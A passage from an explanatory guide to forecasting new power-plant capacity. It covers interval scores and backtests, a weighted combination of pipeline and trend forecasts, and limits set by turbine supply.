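Coverage is the share of past results that fell inside the forecast range. In ten tests, about one result should fall outside a good 90% range, and there is a 7% chance that three or more will. About seven would fall outside the range from the independent draws. Ten years of results are therefore enough to identify a range that is far too narrow, but not to tell an 80% range from a 90% one.

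Coverage alone favors very wide ranges, since a forecast of 0 to 100 GW would never miss. The interval score corrects for this by also penalizing width. For a 90% range, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, so lower is better. In the example, the independent range is 3.3 GW wide and misses by about 4.2 GW in both easy and hard years. Its average score across the three kinds of year is about 59, compared with about 14 for the wider range.

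If the forecaster uses the first two years of the archived monthly lists of American power plants to estimate the inputs, the remaining years allow about eight one-year tests. Tests over longer horizons overlap, so each adds less evidence. Five-year forecasts made in 2018, 2019 and 2020 all depend on the same solar boom, so they are closer to one test than to three.

### Combining the pipeline with a trend

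One way to account for projects missing from the list at long horizons is to scale up the simulated total. If the simulation gives 4 GW for a year four years away, and past lists made four years ahead contained 30% of the capacity that eventually opened, the scaled forecast is about 13 GW. The result is sensitive to small errors in that share. The forecast would be 20 GW if the true share were 20%, and 10 GW if it were 40%.

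A growth trend doesn't depend on the listed share, so it makes sense to give it more weight in later years:

Combined forecast = w × pipeline forecast + (1 − w) × trend forecast.

The weight w can come from the backtest. If the two methods are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the pipeline is the trend's squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors. The typical errors below are made-up examples for a technology that developers can build quickly.

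| Years ahead | Pipeline error | Trend error | Weight on the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 40% | 20% |

If the pipeline gives 10 GW for the fifth year and the trend gives 20 GW, the combined forecast is 18 GW. For reactors, the pipeline should keep nearly all the weight for five years or more.

Weights estimated from only a few past dates will be unreliable, and equal weights may do just as well. The forecaster should correct any consistent bias before setting the weights. If the pipeline forecast has always been too low at five years, giving it a 20% weight reduces the bias in the combined forecast but doesn't remove it. If the trend is fitted partly to planned projects, the combined forecast counts the pipeline twice.

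Forecasters also need to check whether the two methods' errors share a cause. If subsidies suddenly ended, both forecasts would be too high, because the growth rate and the completion rates both come from subsidized years, and averaging the forecasts would not correct this. The newest cancellations on the list might be the first sign of the change, which is a reason to give the pipeline forecast some extra weight after a change in policy.

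### Physical limits

Both methods can forecast more than suppliers are able to deliver. For gas plants, the turbine is the main constraint. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that 30% of the construction and testing has to happen after the turbine is delivered. If a plant takes 30 months to build and its turbine arrives in June 2028, nine months of work still have to follow, so it can't open before about March 2029, whatever its announced date.

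The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the gas capacity the whole country can add in a year. If the last 30% takes nine months, only plants whose turbines arrive by the end of March can open that year. A forecaster can therefore calculate the limit from the number and size of the turbines manufacturers will deliver by then.

The supply limit should be applied within each run of the simulation. In the invented example, if suppliers can support at most 18 GW next year, the average forecast of 16.5 GW is already below the limit, so applying the limit to the average would change nothing. But in an easy year the projects add up to 22.3 GW, and 4.3 GW would have to wait. Applying the limit in every run lowers the average to about 15 GW, and the delayed capacity carries over to the following year.

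A limit is only useful if the equipment is scarce and developers can't easily replace it. Electrolyser factories can already make more than they can sell, so their output wouldn't limit a hydrogen forecast. For scarce equipment, the forecaster should check for imports and for stock that developers bought in advance, since both raise the limit. Manufacturers may also plan new factories, but these are announced projects too, so the forecaster shouldn't count their full output from the announced date.
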